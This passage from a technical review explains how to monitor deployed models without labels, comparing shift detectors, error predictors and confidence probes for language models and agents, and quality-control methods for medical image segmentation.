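Detecting a shift from 10 cases is impressive, but D3M had an advantage in this comparison. Nguyen and colleagues ran it with a 10% false-alarm rate, while their figures for Detectron match those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also left out Detectron's entropy version, which did much better on heart patients. D3M's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50 heart patients, so a hospital that trains the monitor once might get a good one or a nearly useless one.

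Classifiers can also disagree when the base model is right. Amoukou and colleagues describe a perfect classifier whose inputs move into a region where it is still always correct. Another classifier can match it on the old data and contradict it in the new region, so a disagreement test raises a false alarm. Detectron's 5% limit on false alarms applies when the data have not changed, and Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron's power only on shifts known to be harmful.

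Nguyen and colleagues try to close this gap with a proof for an idealised version of D3M, assuming no concept shift. They show that a rise in disagreement of at least $2(\kappa + \epsilon)$ implies a loss of accuracy. The term $\epsilon$ is the allowed error on source data, and $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the total variation distance, the largest difference between source and production in the probability of any set of inputs. But the disagreement between two fixed classifiers can never rise by more than this distance, as they also state in their proof, so no real shift can meet the condition. The evidence that D3M ignores harmless shifts has to come from experiments. In one, a model predicted deaths within 14 days of hospital admission. Its performance hardly changed on patients admitted after the training period, and D3M raised few alarms.

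Amoukou and colleagues compared Detectron with their own monitor on health data. With 2,000 production cases, Detectron detected 96% of harmful shifts, but 61% of its alarms were false. Their monitor detected 40%, and 2% of its alarms were false. However, Detectron also raised alarms in 1,126 of 1,700 tests with 100 cases and no shift. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it should have raised about 85, so it was probably miscalibrated in this experiment. The result is therefore weak evidence about how Detectron performs when set up correctly.

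### Asking for proof of suitability

The methods so far assume that a model is fine until the data show otherwise. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini et al., 2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that accuracy on a user's data is lower than test accuracy by more than a margin $m$. It outputs "suitable" if the data contradict this assumption and "inconclusive" otherwise.

The filter's error predictor uses 12 signals from the base model's output, such as its highest confidence and the gap between its two highest scores, to estimate the probability that each prediction is right. The filter averages these probabilities over the test set and over the user's data, then compares the averages with a t-test. Suppose the averages are 88% and 86%, the allowed drop is 5 points, and the probabilities have a standard deviation of 15 points in both sets. The user's average is then 3 points above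 the limit of 83%. With 1,000 cases in each set, the standard error is 0.7 points and the result is "suitable". With 1,000 test cases but only 50 user cases, the standard error is 2.2 points and the result is "inconclusive".

This limits wrong verdicts of "suitable" to 5% only if the predicted probabilities are calibrated on the user's data. Pouget and colleagues suggest checking this from time to time with a small labelled sample and adjusting the margin:

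$$m' = m + \Delta_{\text{test}} - \Delta_{\text{user}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. If the estimate is 1 point too high on the test set and 4 points too high on the user's sample, a margin of 5 points becomes 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 points.

They tested the filter without this adjustment on satellite images from different years and regions, with a margin of zero. In the roughly 8,400 experiments where accuracy was more than 3 points lower on the user's data than on the test set, the filter never classified the model as suitable. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher, it classified the model as suitable at least 80% of the time. The nearly 29,000 experiments in total reused 46 user datasets and three trained models, so they are much less varied than one might expect from so many. The filter is designed for covariate shift, and using it regularly requires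 a correction for repeated testing.

### What each design needs

| Design | Needed during use | Valid under repeated looks | Main condition for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | True labels | Yes | Independent cases |
| Amoukou and colleagues | Error predictor | Yes | False flags don't become more common |
| Zhang and colleagues | A few true labels and many synthetic ones | Yes | True labels come from a random sample of current cases |
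| Detectron | Source data and new training for each batch | No | Controls false alarms only when the data have not changed |
| D3M | Stored disagreement rates and a special last layer | No | Controls false alarms only when the data have not changed |
| Suitability filter | Error predictor and test set | Only with a correction | Error predictor is calibrated on the new data |

For a lender with no recent labels, Amoukou and colleagues' method is the most suitable for a long-running monitor with few false alarms. Detectron is better for a single decision based on very few cases, such as whether to use a model at a new branch. If the lender can label even a few random cases each week, Zhang and colleagues' method has the stronger guarantee, and it can detect concept shift.

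### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance should depend on what errors cost. Suppose a lender decides on 1,000 loans a month and each wrong decision costs $5,000. One extra percentage point of error then costs $50,000 a month, or $600,000 a year. If retraining costs $250,000 and its benefit lasts a year, it pays for itself once the error rate has risen by about 0.4 points.

A monitor may be unable to detect such a small rise. With 1,000 test loans, the source margin alone is 3.9 points, and reducing it to 0.4 points would take more than 90,000 loans under Hoeffding's formula. The lender should know that the smallest rise the monitor can detect is larger than the tolerance. It can reduce the margin by collecting more source labels or using a tighter bound.

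Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit, such as an alarm when accuracy falls below 80%, or a relative one. A relative tolerance of 50% would allow an error of 12.2% to rise to 18.3%. A fixed limit avoids uncertainty about the source error and is often easier to justify to people who don't know how the model performed in testing.

### Choosing the batch size

The sequential methods carry evidence over from one batch to the next, so the batch size mainly determines how often the monitor updates. Detectron, D3M and the suitability filter test each batch separately. If nothing changes, weekly tests at the 5% level produce an average of 2.6 false alarms a year, and monthly tests produce 0.6. Monthly tests also detect smaller shifts because each batch contains more cases, but a sudden failure could go unnoticed for weeks.

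Nguyen and colleagues let users choose the batch size and warn that small batches give noisier results and more alarms. Staff who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore all alarms. A hospital with a high-risk model might still prefer small batches if someone has time to check each alarm.

### Responding to an alarm

An alarm from a label-free monitor justifies investigation, but usually not retraining. Suppose harmful shifts occur in 10 of 100 quarters, and a monitor detects half of these shifts and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other quarters. It would raise about 5 correct alarms and 4.5 false ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be false.

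The next step is therefore to label a random sample of recent cases, if possible. For loans, experienced loan officers may have to review applications, although their judgments can also be wrong. Meanwhile, the lender can send the cases with the highest predicted error to a person instead of using the model's answer. This limits the damage and costs less than switching the model off.

Withholding answers can also do harm. Ginsberg and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose patients receive worse care because a monitor has ruled out a useful model. They also report that Detectron quickly raised an alarm for people with darker skin when tested with a model trained on photographs of light-skinned celebrities. The alarm was useful, but they recommend collecting more diverse training data as the remedy.

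Retraining makes sense once labels confirm the problem, and it needs labels from current conditions. If familiar borrowers now default more often, retraining on the old loans would teach the model the same outdated pattern. The new model also needs a new test set, a new upper bound on source error and a newly trained error predictor. The monitor has to restart its running average, because the old model's errors are little help in estimating the new one's.

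## Predicting the errors of language models

A loan model gives one of two answers, and the lender later learns which was right. A language model's answers are harder to check. If a customer asks the lender's language model what happens after an early repayment, hundreds of differently worded replies could be correct, so a person or program has to grade the reply. Researchers compare short answers with a reference text, run tests on programs the model writes, or have another language model judge the reply. These graders make mistakes, and an error predictor learns to predict their grades, including the wrong ones.

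Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Their inputs vary widely too. Every loan application has the same columns, but a language model may receive a contract, an arithmetic problem and a broken program within an hour. An error predictor will soon have to handle tasks unlike any in its training data, so its usefulness depends mainly on how well it transfers to new subjects, new types of task and newer models.

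The basic method is the same as for loans, but it uses graded replies instead of repayment outcomes. The designs below differ mainly in the error predictor's inputs.

### First results from 2022

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested two methods on models of up to 52 billion parameters from the AI company Anthropic. The first needs no training. The model answers a question, then receives the question and its own answer and labels the answer "true" or "false". The probability of "true" serves as its confidence. These probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%, unless the prompt contained worked examples.

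The second method trains the model to predict, from the question alone, whether it will answer correctly. The model first answers each question 30 times. If 20 answers are right, the target is 20/30, or 67%. The developers then add an extra output to the network and train the whole network to predict these targets. A model can also have a high target by guessing. If the question asks for any composite number up to 100, for example, a random guess in that range is right about three quarters of the time.

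Kadavath and colleagues trained one predictor only on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and another on four tasks. The table shows AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower Brier scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
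|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the predictor trained on trivia was very good at ranking questions by difficulty, but its probabilities were wrong, and its Brier score was more than four times that of the predictor trained on arithmetic. On the last-word task, it gave low probabilities to almost everything and did worse than always predicting 50%.

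There is also no simple way to correct the probabilities for new tasks. On the school maths problems, the trivia predictor's probabilities were mostly too low, while those of the predictor trained on four tasks were too high.

### Probes on the model's internal activity

A probe is a small model that reads the values inside a network. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one of the simplest kinds:

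1. Feed a question to the language model and record the values in one layer at the question's last token (a word or part of a word), before the model writes anything.
2. Let the model answer, and grade the answer.
3. Average the recorded values over all correctly answered questions ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and over all the others ($\mu_{\text{false}}$).
4. Score a new question, with recorded values $h$, by how far it lies in the direction from the second average to the first:

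$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{\text{true}} + \mu_{\text{false}}).$$

Real layers have thousands of values, but this example uses two. If the averages are (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones, then $w$ is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new question with the values (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, which is on the "right" side. The second value has no effect because it is the same in both averages.

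They trained probes on TriviaQA for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested the probes on other subjects. They compared the probes with the models' stated confidence, from 0% to 100%, and with an assessor, a separate model that is given only the question. This assessor was a logistic regression on an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text's meaning. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

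| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same source as training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School maths problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The assessor was slightly better on trivia but did worse on most new subjects, and on arithmetic it was below chance. It had probably learned which trivia topics were hard, which does not help predict arithmetic errors. The probes transferred much better, though not to the school maths problems, which take several steps of reasoning. Some individual models were exceptions. For the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, the model's stated confidence predicted its arithmetic errors better (0.91) than the probe did (0.84).

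Probes also need little training data. About 160 graded questions gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000. But a probe's score is not a probability, and the tests measured only ranking.

Similar probes can work for programming. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model's first attempt at a task would pass its tests. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. The 444 tasks all came from one benchmark, so this result doesn't show whether the probe transfers to other benchmarks.

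A probe that uses only the question may become less useful as models reason for longer before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested the open model GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting. A linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.64, while a small neural network with the same inputs reached 0.76. But the neural network was worse than the linear probe at another task, predicting how often the model would succeed on a question.

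Using the first part of a reply may improve predictions of whether the answer will be correct, but the text itself also contains clues. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their input through the same layers several times. Among replies that had not stated an answer within the first 48 tokens, a probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758. A simple classifier that counted words in the prompt and those 48 tokens reached 0.641. A fine-tuned language model predicted correctness better than the simple classifier from the same text, and the probe did not outperform every fine-tuned model. The test included only 45 wrong answers, so the figures are imprecise.

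### Assessors that see only the question

An assessor can reject a question before the language model runs. Assessors also work for models whose internal values are secret. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tested such assessors in *PredictaBoard*, using the graded answers of 41 language models to MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 11,000 multiple-choice exam questions. For each model they trained 12 assessors, one for each combination of four ways of turning a question into numbers and three kinds of classifier.

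Most of the 492 pairs were barely better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The assessors in *No Answer Needed* reached 0.76 to 0.85 on trivia using embeddings from the same OpenAI model. Errors on trivia may be easier to predict because the topic of a question often shows how obscure the answer is.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured the highest answer rate at which the language model stays within a set error tolerance. Suppose a model is right on 75% of questions and the tolerance is 10% of the questions it answers. A perfect assessor would let it answer 83% of all questions (0.75/0.90). If the assessor picked questions at random, the model would still be wrong on 25% of those it answered, so no answer rate above zero would reliably meet the tolerance.

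The best pairs did well at a tolerance of 20%, which is not demanding when the best model is 75% accurate. Answer rates dropped sharply at 10% and were close to zero below 5% for every assessor. A lender that can accept only one wrong reply in a hundred would have to withhold nearly all replies.

The assessors were then tested on BIG-Bench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, without further training. Answer rates were lower still, and the pairs that did best on the exam questions no longer did best. A user therefore can't choose an assessor for a new task by its results on an old one.

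*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tries to improve transfer by replacing embeddings with 18 ratings of what a task demands. The same scales apply to any task, so an assessor can in principle compare a new kind of task with old ones. The paper reports high predictive power on new tasks and benchmarks.

### Follow-up questions

*Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) describes a predictor for models available only through a company's online service. The language model first answers a question. A program then asks it roughly 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and records the probability of "yes" for each. A logistic regression learns to predict from these probabilities whether the answer is right.

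The replies don't have to be truthful. If a model nearly always replies that it can explain its answer, the regression gives that reply little weight. Replacing the follow-up questions with unrelated text still produced useful signals, though usually weaker ones. If the service doesn't reveal probabilities, the program can estimate them by asking each question several times and counting the replies. In one test, this lowered AUROC by less than 0.02.

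The table compares the method's AUROC with that of asking the model a single question about its confidence after it has answered. Natural Questions and SQuAD are sets of factual questions.

| Task and language model | One confidence question | About 50 follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, LLaMA3-70B | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD, LLaMA3-70B | 0.78 | 0.89 |
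| SQuAD, GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| School maths problems, GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Programming contests, GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The method worked much better for the open LLaMA3 models than for GPT-4o-mini on factual questions. On Natural Questions, the extra questions did not help with GPT-4o-mini at all, and checking whether ten sampled answers agreed worked slightly better (0.70). This is a weakness, because such a method is most useful for closed commercial models. The results on maths and programming are more encouraging, because a single confidence question was almost useless there.

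### Simply asking the model how sure it is

How well a model's stated confidence predicts its errors depends heavily on when the model is asked for it. For LLaMA3-8B on Natural Questions, Sam and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.51 when they asked before the model answered and 0.85 when they asked afterwards. This may partly explain why stated confidence did so much worse than probes in *No Answer Needed*, which compared methods of predicting success in advance.

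How well errors can be predicted also depends on the model. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained a separate language model to predict whether other models' answers were right, and compared this with asking each model directly whether its own answers were right. They used MMLU, an older set of exam questions.

| Model under test | AUROC, asking the model | AUROC, trained predictor | Calibration error, asking the model | Calibration error, trained predictor |
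|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.584 | 0.849 | 20.0 points | 2.5 points |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.876 | 4.2 points | 1.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.877 | 7.4 points | 2.9 points |

When asked how likely its answers were to be correct, Qwen3-32B, a newer model that reasons before answering, ranked them almost as well as the trained predictor did. Its probabilities still needed correction, but a rising curve fitted to some graded answers could correct them without a second language model. For Llama3-70B, the trained predictor was far better on both measures.

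### One predictor for many language models

The predictor in this table is a single model with 8 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues trained it on the graded answers of eight language models. Its input is the name of the model that answered, the question and the full reply. Unlike a probe or an assessor, it can check the reply against what it has learned about the subject. It can also learn that a particular model often fails at certain types of question, or that some phrasings are associated with wrong answers.

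This design works only if a model has no great advantage in predicting its own errors, and Xiao and colleagues found little sign of one. When they trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether an answer would be right, Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's 78.2%. This is weak evidence, because Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would do as well. In a more informative comparison, the models also saw the replies, and Qwen predicted Llama's errors better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the answers.

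Kadavath and colleagues found that models had a small advantage in predicting their own success. They compared two models of equal size trained on different text, using questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's predicted chance of success was about 6 percentage points higher on the questions only it could answer than on those only the other could. The success of probes doesn't establish whether models have this advantage, because *No Answer Needed* compared a model's internal values with text embeddings, not with another language model's internal values.

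### How far ranking and calibration transfer

The next table compares predictors trained on the target task or model with predictors trained on something else. All figures are AUROC.

| Predictor | Change | Trained on the target | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | SQuAD to Natural Questions | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Follow-up questions | Natural Questions to SQuAD | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Follow-up questions | LLaMA3-3B to LLaMA3-8B | 0.95 | 0.84 |
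| Follow-up questions | LLaMA3-8B to LLaMA3-70B | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Shared predictor | MMLU to TriviaQA | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shared predictor | Eight known models to Phi-3-mini | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Shared predictor | Eight known models to Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The follow-up predictor lost between 0.05 and 0.11. When moved from Natural Questions to SQuAD, it was barely better than asking a single confidence question, which scored 0.78 and needs no training. All four of its tests used LLaMA3 models, so how well it transfers between commercial models is unknown.

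After each change, the shared predictor ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on the target. But MMLU and TriviaQA both mostly test factual knowledge, so switching between them was a much smaller change than the 2022 one from trivia to programming. The largest unfamiliar model had only 32 billion parameters. A small predictor that relies partly on stored knowledge of the answers could do worse with today's strongest models, because it often couldn't check their replies.

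Calibration worsened more. The shared predictor's calibration error was at most 2.9 percentage points for the two unfamiliar models but 10.5 points on TriviaQA, where a predictor trained on that dataset had an error of 2.3 points. This matters more for estimating accuracy, because an average of these probabilities could be wrong by up to 10.5 points.

Recalibrating on 5% of the new dataset reduced the error to 3.1 points. That took about 700 graded answers, which is enough to estimate the accuracy directly to within 3 or 4 points. A lender that can grade this many answers doesn't need an error predictor to estimate the model's accuracy on that workload, though the predictor would still help it choose which answers to check.

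### Transfer between programming tasks

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested six predictors under larger changes. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged whether the programs were correct. Predictors trained on one programming language were tested on another, and predictors trained on algorithm puzzles were tested on practical tasks and vice versa.

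One of their methods first looks for the part of the model's internal activity that controls its verdict. A training program copies candidate parts from one run of the model into another and keeps the part that makes the second run give the first run's verdict. A probe then reads only this part to predict whether the verdict is right. For Qwen3-Coder, when the programming language changed, the probe's AUROC was on average 0.04 higher than that of any other type of method. This advantage wasn't consistent on gpt-oss-20b or on a new benchmark. No method reliably predicted wrong verdicts across benchmarks.

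Predictors of whether the program itself was correct transferred better, but largely because they distinguished hard problems from easy ones. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, of which nine are correct, and ten for a hard problem, of which one is correct. A predictor that gives all the programs for the easy problem the same high score and all those for the hard problem the same low score has an AUROC of 0.90, but it can't help choose among the programs for either problem. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the overall AUROC and how well a predictor ranks the answers to each problem.

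### Agents on long tasks

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict success on programming tasks with a method from school testing. They estimate an ability for the language model ($\theta_m$), an ability for the scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and instructions ($\theta_s$), and a difficulty for the task ($\beta_j$):

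$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j)}}.$$

A model with an ability of 1.0, using a scaffold with an ability of 0.5, has a 38% chance of success on a task with a difficulty of 2.0. A scaffold with an ability of 1.5 would raise the chance to 62%.

For a new task, a regression estimates the difficulty from the task description, the existing code, the tests and a reference solution. On all four benchmarks, the method predicted success on unseen tasks significantly better than each agent's average success rate did. Benchmark designers have all of this material, but someone about to give an agent a new task has no reference solution. The method also can't predict the results of a new language model until it has data on that model.

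The task alone can't explain every failure. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gave each agent four attempts at programming tasks that required it to keep building on its own code. Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of runs but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once, so it failed in about 63% of its runs on those tasks. A predictor given only the task can't distinguish those failures from the successes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was more consistent, succeeding in 17.8% of runs and solving 24.6% of the tasks at least once.

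Success rates also vary by type of task. Across all agents, 15.0% of runs succeeded on optimisation tasks and only 2.9% on version upgrades, so the same agent's success rate could change greatly if users asked for a different mix of tasks.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) argues that predictors should identify the cause of a failure as well as the failure. Knowing the cause is useful because an agent can try again after a bad run, while a task that is too hard should go to a stronger model or a person.

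A predictor can also use signals from a run in progress, but early signals may be misleading. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied agents that answer questions through long online research. In successful runs, confidence at the last step was 15 percentage points above its average over the first 70% of the run. In failed runs, it was 6 points below that average. Halfway through, an agent may be confident in a false lead, or unsure but still able to find a better line of search. A prediction made at the last step comes too late to save much of the run's cost.

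Training can improve the early signal, at least in simple settings. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter agent to state at each step how likely the whole task was to succeed. The agent attempted each task several times, and the training rewarded confidence that matched the final outcomes. In recorded runs of text games and simulated shopping, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. In live runs of one of the games, the calibration error fell from 42 to under 12 percentage points. These tasks are much simpler than open-ended research, so it isn't clear that the same training would solve the problem described in *Last Step Matters*.

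*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead trains a predictor on the record of the whole run, including how confidence changed from step to step. The paper reports that the predictor improved confidence estimates on other tasks without retraining. The predictor can help a user decide whether to check a finished result, but it can't reduce what a failed run costs, because the run is already over.

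### Intervals for a new workload

No published study seems to have put prediction intervals around a language model's accuracy on an unlabelled workload of a new type and measured their coverage. Most of the work above predicts errors in single answers or runs and reports AUROC.

The earlier paper *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) estimates a model's accuracy on a whole dataset. Like the method for damaged loan data, it uses percentiles of the model's confidence, but it trains its regression on other datasets instead of damaged copies. It too gives a single number with no range around it.

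The closest work on intervals is *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), which constructs them for the score of an untested model on a known benchmark. For example, it can predict a larger model's score from the results of smaller models in the same family. A lender has the opposite problem: it knows its language model but not the questions customers will ask next month.

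Sam and colleagues also report guaranteed lower limits on how often the follow-up predictor is right about the language model's answers, such as 74% for LLaMA3-8B on Natural Questions. These are not limits on the language model's own accuracy, and they hold only for questions from the same source as the predictor's training data.

The method of Elder and colleagues could in principle fill this gap by using whole tasks instead of drift scenarios. Graded answers to many benchmarks already exist, so the data would be easier to obtain than for loans. But a conformal guarantee would require the new workload to be exchangeable with the benchmarks. That assumption is hard to defend because people choose benchmarks for their difficulty, while customers can write about any topic.

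## Monitoring models in medical imaging

Hospitals, like lenders, often use models without knowing the right answers. Lenders have to wait for them, whereas hospitals usually lack them because expert time is expensive. To check a model that traces the blood vessels in a photograph of the retina, for example, an expert has to draw the vessels by hand. This can take up to five hours per image, according to *Conformal Performance Range Prediction for Segmentation Output Quality Control* (Wundram, Fischer and colleagues, 2024).

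Tracing vessels is a segmentation task, in which the base model marks the pixels that belong to an organ, a tumour or another structure. Few outlines are completely right or wrong, so an error predictor for segmentation estimates a score. The most common one is the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline $A$ and an expert's outline $B$:

$$\text{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

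If a model marks 900 pixels as liver, a radiologist marks 1,100, and 800 pixels are in both outlines, the Dice score is 1,600/2,000 = 0.8. Identical outlines score 1, and outlines that don't overlap score 0.

### Testing an outline on known cases

Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, proposed a way to estimate this score without an expert's outline of the new scan. Their idea is that a good outline contains enough information to find the same organ in other scans. The method has four steps:

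1. The base model outlines an organ in a new scan.
2. A program builds a small model from this one scan, treating the outline as correct.
3. The small model outlines the same organ in a set of reference scans, for which experts have already drawn outlines.
4. The program computes the Dice score for each reference scan and takes the highest as its estimate for the new outline.

If $F$ is the small model, $J_k$ a reference scan and $R_k$ the expert's outline of it, the estimate is

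$$\hat{D} = \max_{k}\ \text{Dice}\big(F(J_k),\, R_k\big).$$

Suppose the small model scores 0.91, 0.72 and 0.40 on three reference scans. The estimate is the highest score, 0.91. The average would be a poor guide because a model built from one scan works only on people with similar anatomy, so low scores on other people's scans are normal.

Valindria and colleagues tested the method on whole-body scans of 35 healthy volunteers. They used three base models, each of which outlined 15 structures per person, for a total of 525 outlines per model. They built the small model in three ways. The best was image registration, which stretches one scan until it matches another and carries the outline along. The last column of the table gives the share of outlines that each version correctly sorted into bad (Dice below 0.6), medium and good (0.8 or higher).

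| Small model | Average error in Dice | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Image registration | 0.05–0.07 | 81–89% |
| Random forest | 0.12–0.17 | 62–78% |
| Small neural network | 0.21–0.25 | 59–69% |

Some of these cases were trivial because one base model usually failed to mark any adrenal gland, and an empty outline always gets the correct estimate of zero. Registration sorted 81% of that model's outlines correctly, or 76% without the outlines that scored zero.

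In another test, Valindria and colleagues deliberately weakened a base model to see whether the method would detect the failures. It did, except for the bladder, which is so bright in one type of scan that even a bad outline was apparently enough for the small model to find it in a reference scan.

### Large studies of heart scans

UK Biobank, a British health study, has collected heart scans from thousands of volunteers, too many for experts to check every outline. Robinson, Valindria and colleagues (2019) applied reverse classification accuracy to these scans in *Automated Quality Control in Image Segmentation*, using 100 reference scans and the registration method, and counted a Dice score of 0.7 or more as good.

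The method took about 11 minutes per scan, too slow to tell staff that an image is unusable while the patient is still in the scanner. Robinson, Oktay and colleagues had already tried a faster approach, direct regression, in *Real-time Prediction of Segmentation Quality* (2018). They trained a neural network on 12,880 outlines with known Dice scores to predict the score from the scan and the outline. The network takes 40 milliseconds on a graphics processor. They also trained a version on scores from reverse classification accuracy, for users who don't have thousands of expert outlines.

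| Method | Outlines tested | Average error in Dice | Sorted correctly as good or poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse classification, outlines from a random forest | 4,805 | 0.035 | 95% |
| Reverse classification, outlines from a neural network | 900 | 0.089 | 99.8% |
| Direct regression | 1,610 | 0.031 | 97% |
| Direct regression, trained on reverse classification scores | 288 | 0.139 | 91% |

The second row has the best sorting result but a larger error than the first. All 900 outlines in this row were good, and most scored far above the 0.7 limit, so even rough estimates classified them correctly. This row therefore shows only that false alarms were rare.

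The first row is a better test because it includes failures. The 2019 paper states that 589 outlines were poor and that the method identified 443 of them. But its published error rates fit only if 589 is the number of outlines the method flagged. On that reading, 520 outlines were poor. The method found 443 (85%) and missed 77, and a quarter of its flags were false alarms.

These results are for the whole heart. For the muscular wall of the left ventricle alone, the method sorted only 45% of the random forest's outlines correctly and 5% of the neural network's, because it rated nearly all of the good ones as poor. One likely reason is that the wall is thin, so slight misalignments during registration can make a good outline look bad. Moving a strip 5 pixels wide sideways by one pixel lowers its Dice score to 0.8, while a chamber 40 pixels wide would still score about 0.98. Robinson and colleagues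 recommend measuring the distance between the outlines' edges for such structures. With a limit of 2 millimetres on the average distance, the method sorted at least 97% of the wall outlines correctly.

They also ran the method on 7,250 scans without expert outlines. A clinician had rated each outline from 0 to 6 after looking at three layers of the heart. The estimates generally rose with these ratings, but the ratings were crude. In one case the clinician rated a clearly bad outline 5 out of 6, while the method gave it a low score.

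### Regression on new patients

The direct regression network is an error predictor of the kind a lender might train, and it has the same weakness under a shift. All of its training outlines came from random forests, and Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned to recognise only the mistakes random forests make. They also used several outlines of each scan, so unless they kept these together when splitting the data, the network was tested partly on hearts it had seen in training.

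*Deep Generative Model-based Quality Control for Cardiac MRI Segmentation* (2020) measured how a regression network's error changed with the patient population. The network was developed on UK Biobank volunteers, who are mostly healthy, and its predicted scores had an average error of 0.06 on other UK Biobank volunteers. The error rose to 0.17 on a dataset with many more heart patients. The correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.97 on both datasets, so a hospital could probably correct most of the error by fitting a straight line to a few scans with expert outlines.

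The paper's own method doesn't need poor outlines for training, so it can't overfit to one model's mistakes. Its error was 0.07 on the volunteers and 0.03 on the patients.

### An interval for each scan

None of these methods indicates how far off a particular estimate may be. Wundram and colleagues add an interval, using the normalised conformal method described earlier. They start with the base model's own probabilities. If $p_i$ is the probability that pixel $i$ belongs to a vessel, the expected numbers of correctly marked, wrongly marked and missed pixels are

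$$\text{TP} = \sum_{p_i > 0.5} p_i, \qquad \text{FP} = \sum_{p_i > 0.5} (1-p_i), \qquad \text{FN} = \sum_{p_i < 0.5} p_i,$$

and the estimated Dice score is $\hat{y} = 2\,\text{TP}/(2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN})$. Suppose a model marks 1,000 pixels as vessel with an average probability of 0.9, and gives the other 9,000 an average of 0.02. It expects 900 correct pixels, 100 wrong ones and 180 missed ones, so the estimate is 1,800/2,080, or about 0.87.

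This estimate is too high if the model is overconfident. Wundram and colleagues therefore produce several plausible outlines of each image, for example with ten separately trained networks. They use the standard deviation of the outlines' estimated scores as the predicted error in the conformal method, with a target of 90% coverage.

Wundram and colleagues tested five ways of producing the outlines on 800 retinal photographs, using 600 for training, 40 for calibration and 160 for testing. Three methods reached 90% coverage, and two fell slightly short. The researchers suspect that poor uncertainty estimates and small differences between the calibration and test images caused the shortfall. Chance could also explain it, because with so few calibration and test images, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

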